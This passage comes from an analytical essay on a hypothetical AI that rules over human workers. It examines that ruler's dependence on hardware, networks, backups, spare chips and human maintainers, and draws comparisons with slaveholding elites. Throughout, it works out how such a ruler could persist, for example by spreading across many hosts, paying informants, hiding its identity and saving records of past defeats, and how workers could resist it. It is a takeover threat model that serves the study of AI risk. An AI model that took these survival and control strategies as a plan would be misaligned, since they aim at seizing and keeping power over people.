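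Both cases show that machines far apart can train a model together, but both still have shared dependencies. INTELLECT-2 had only about a thirtieth as many parameters as Mistral Large 4, started from an existing model and still needed its central machines. Microsoft's two sites can train together only while the network between them works, and somebody has to repair that network.

An AI ruler could go without training for a long time, since its weights do not wear out. But it might need training to build robots that could do its workers' jobs. Workers who wrecked only the largest sites might not end the AI's rule, but they might still delay their own replacement, which would preserve their leverage for another attempt.

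### What copying does not fix

Copies of a model have the same faults, so a misleading message that fools one will probably fool the others, wherever they run. Their hardware may also have faults in common. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) designed the large majority of the world's AI hardware. A flaw in one company's chips, or in the software that controls them, could therefore affect sites on several continents.

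Copies also need a network to act as one ruler. If workers cut a site's outside connections, the copies inside might keep running but could no longer direct anyone elsewhere. If the network split in two, the copies in each half might go on governing without knowing what the others had ordered. They would share the same aims and might agree on most things, but they could still promise the same spare parts to different crews.

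Besides its weights, an AI ruler would need to save records of who its workers were, what it had promised them and which machines were broken. These records would change every hour, while the weights might stay the same for months. In the Gulf, Amazon lost customer data that was stored in only one zone or region. An AI restarted from its weights without recent records would be as capable as before but might not know why it had been off.

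The effect of aging hardware also depends on how many spare chips the AI has. Suppose that chips fail at random after an average of four years, that nobody replaces them, and that software can move work to whatever still runs. An AI that needs 1.6 million chips would fall short in about three months if it started with 1.7 million, and in about nine years if it started with 16 million. If it had 1.7 million and needed only 1,600, its chips could last 28 years. Its cooling and power equipment would almost certainly fail long before that, so the AI would depend more on the people who maintain the buildings than on those who make the chips.

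Those people are harder to copy than anything else the AI depends on. An AI can send a terabyte to a new city in hours over a fast connection, but someone there has to provide the building, pay for the power and replace the fans. Moving its 200 servers from one data center to 200 offices would leave the AI with 200 sets of hosts. Each host could do less damage than a technician at a large site, but would be harder to vet and guard. If the AI paid hosts well, some might report the others, much as Roman senators expected slaves to report a plot. If it hid its identity, the hosts might not know what they were hosting.

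### Copies and heirs

The heirs, deputies and younger officers who can replace members of a human ruling group are already alive, and they learn the work while they wait. They are like spare servers that the family or the state pays to keep running. When Iran's supreme leader died, the regime filled the post in eight days. Kimi K3 started from a stored file in 13 minutes, but it could do so only because sixteen working chips were free.

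Human elites can also recruit. Any free family in Virginia with enough money could buy people and join the masters, and Cortés recruited an army from the Aztecs' enemies. An AI ruler could recruit human allies too, but it could not turn them into running copies of itself. If it lost all its hardware, those allies would be in charge and it would depend on them to restore it, though they might prefer to keep the power.

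A planter's son might notice a danger that his father had missed, but a restored copy of an AI would have the same blind spots as before. If workers had beaten the old copies with a trick, the same trick might work again unless the AI had saved a record of how it lost.

An AI also depends more than a human ruling class does on workers to replace its losses. The world's stock of AI hardware has recently doubled about every seven and a half months, so an AI that lost half its chips could recover in well under a year if people kept building them. A ruling class that lost half its members and took in no outsiders might need a generation to regain its numbers, since even a fast-growing population takes about 25 years to double. But the survivors could raise their children without help from the people they ruled, though few slaveholding families would have wanted to.
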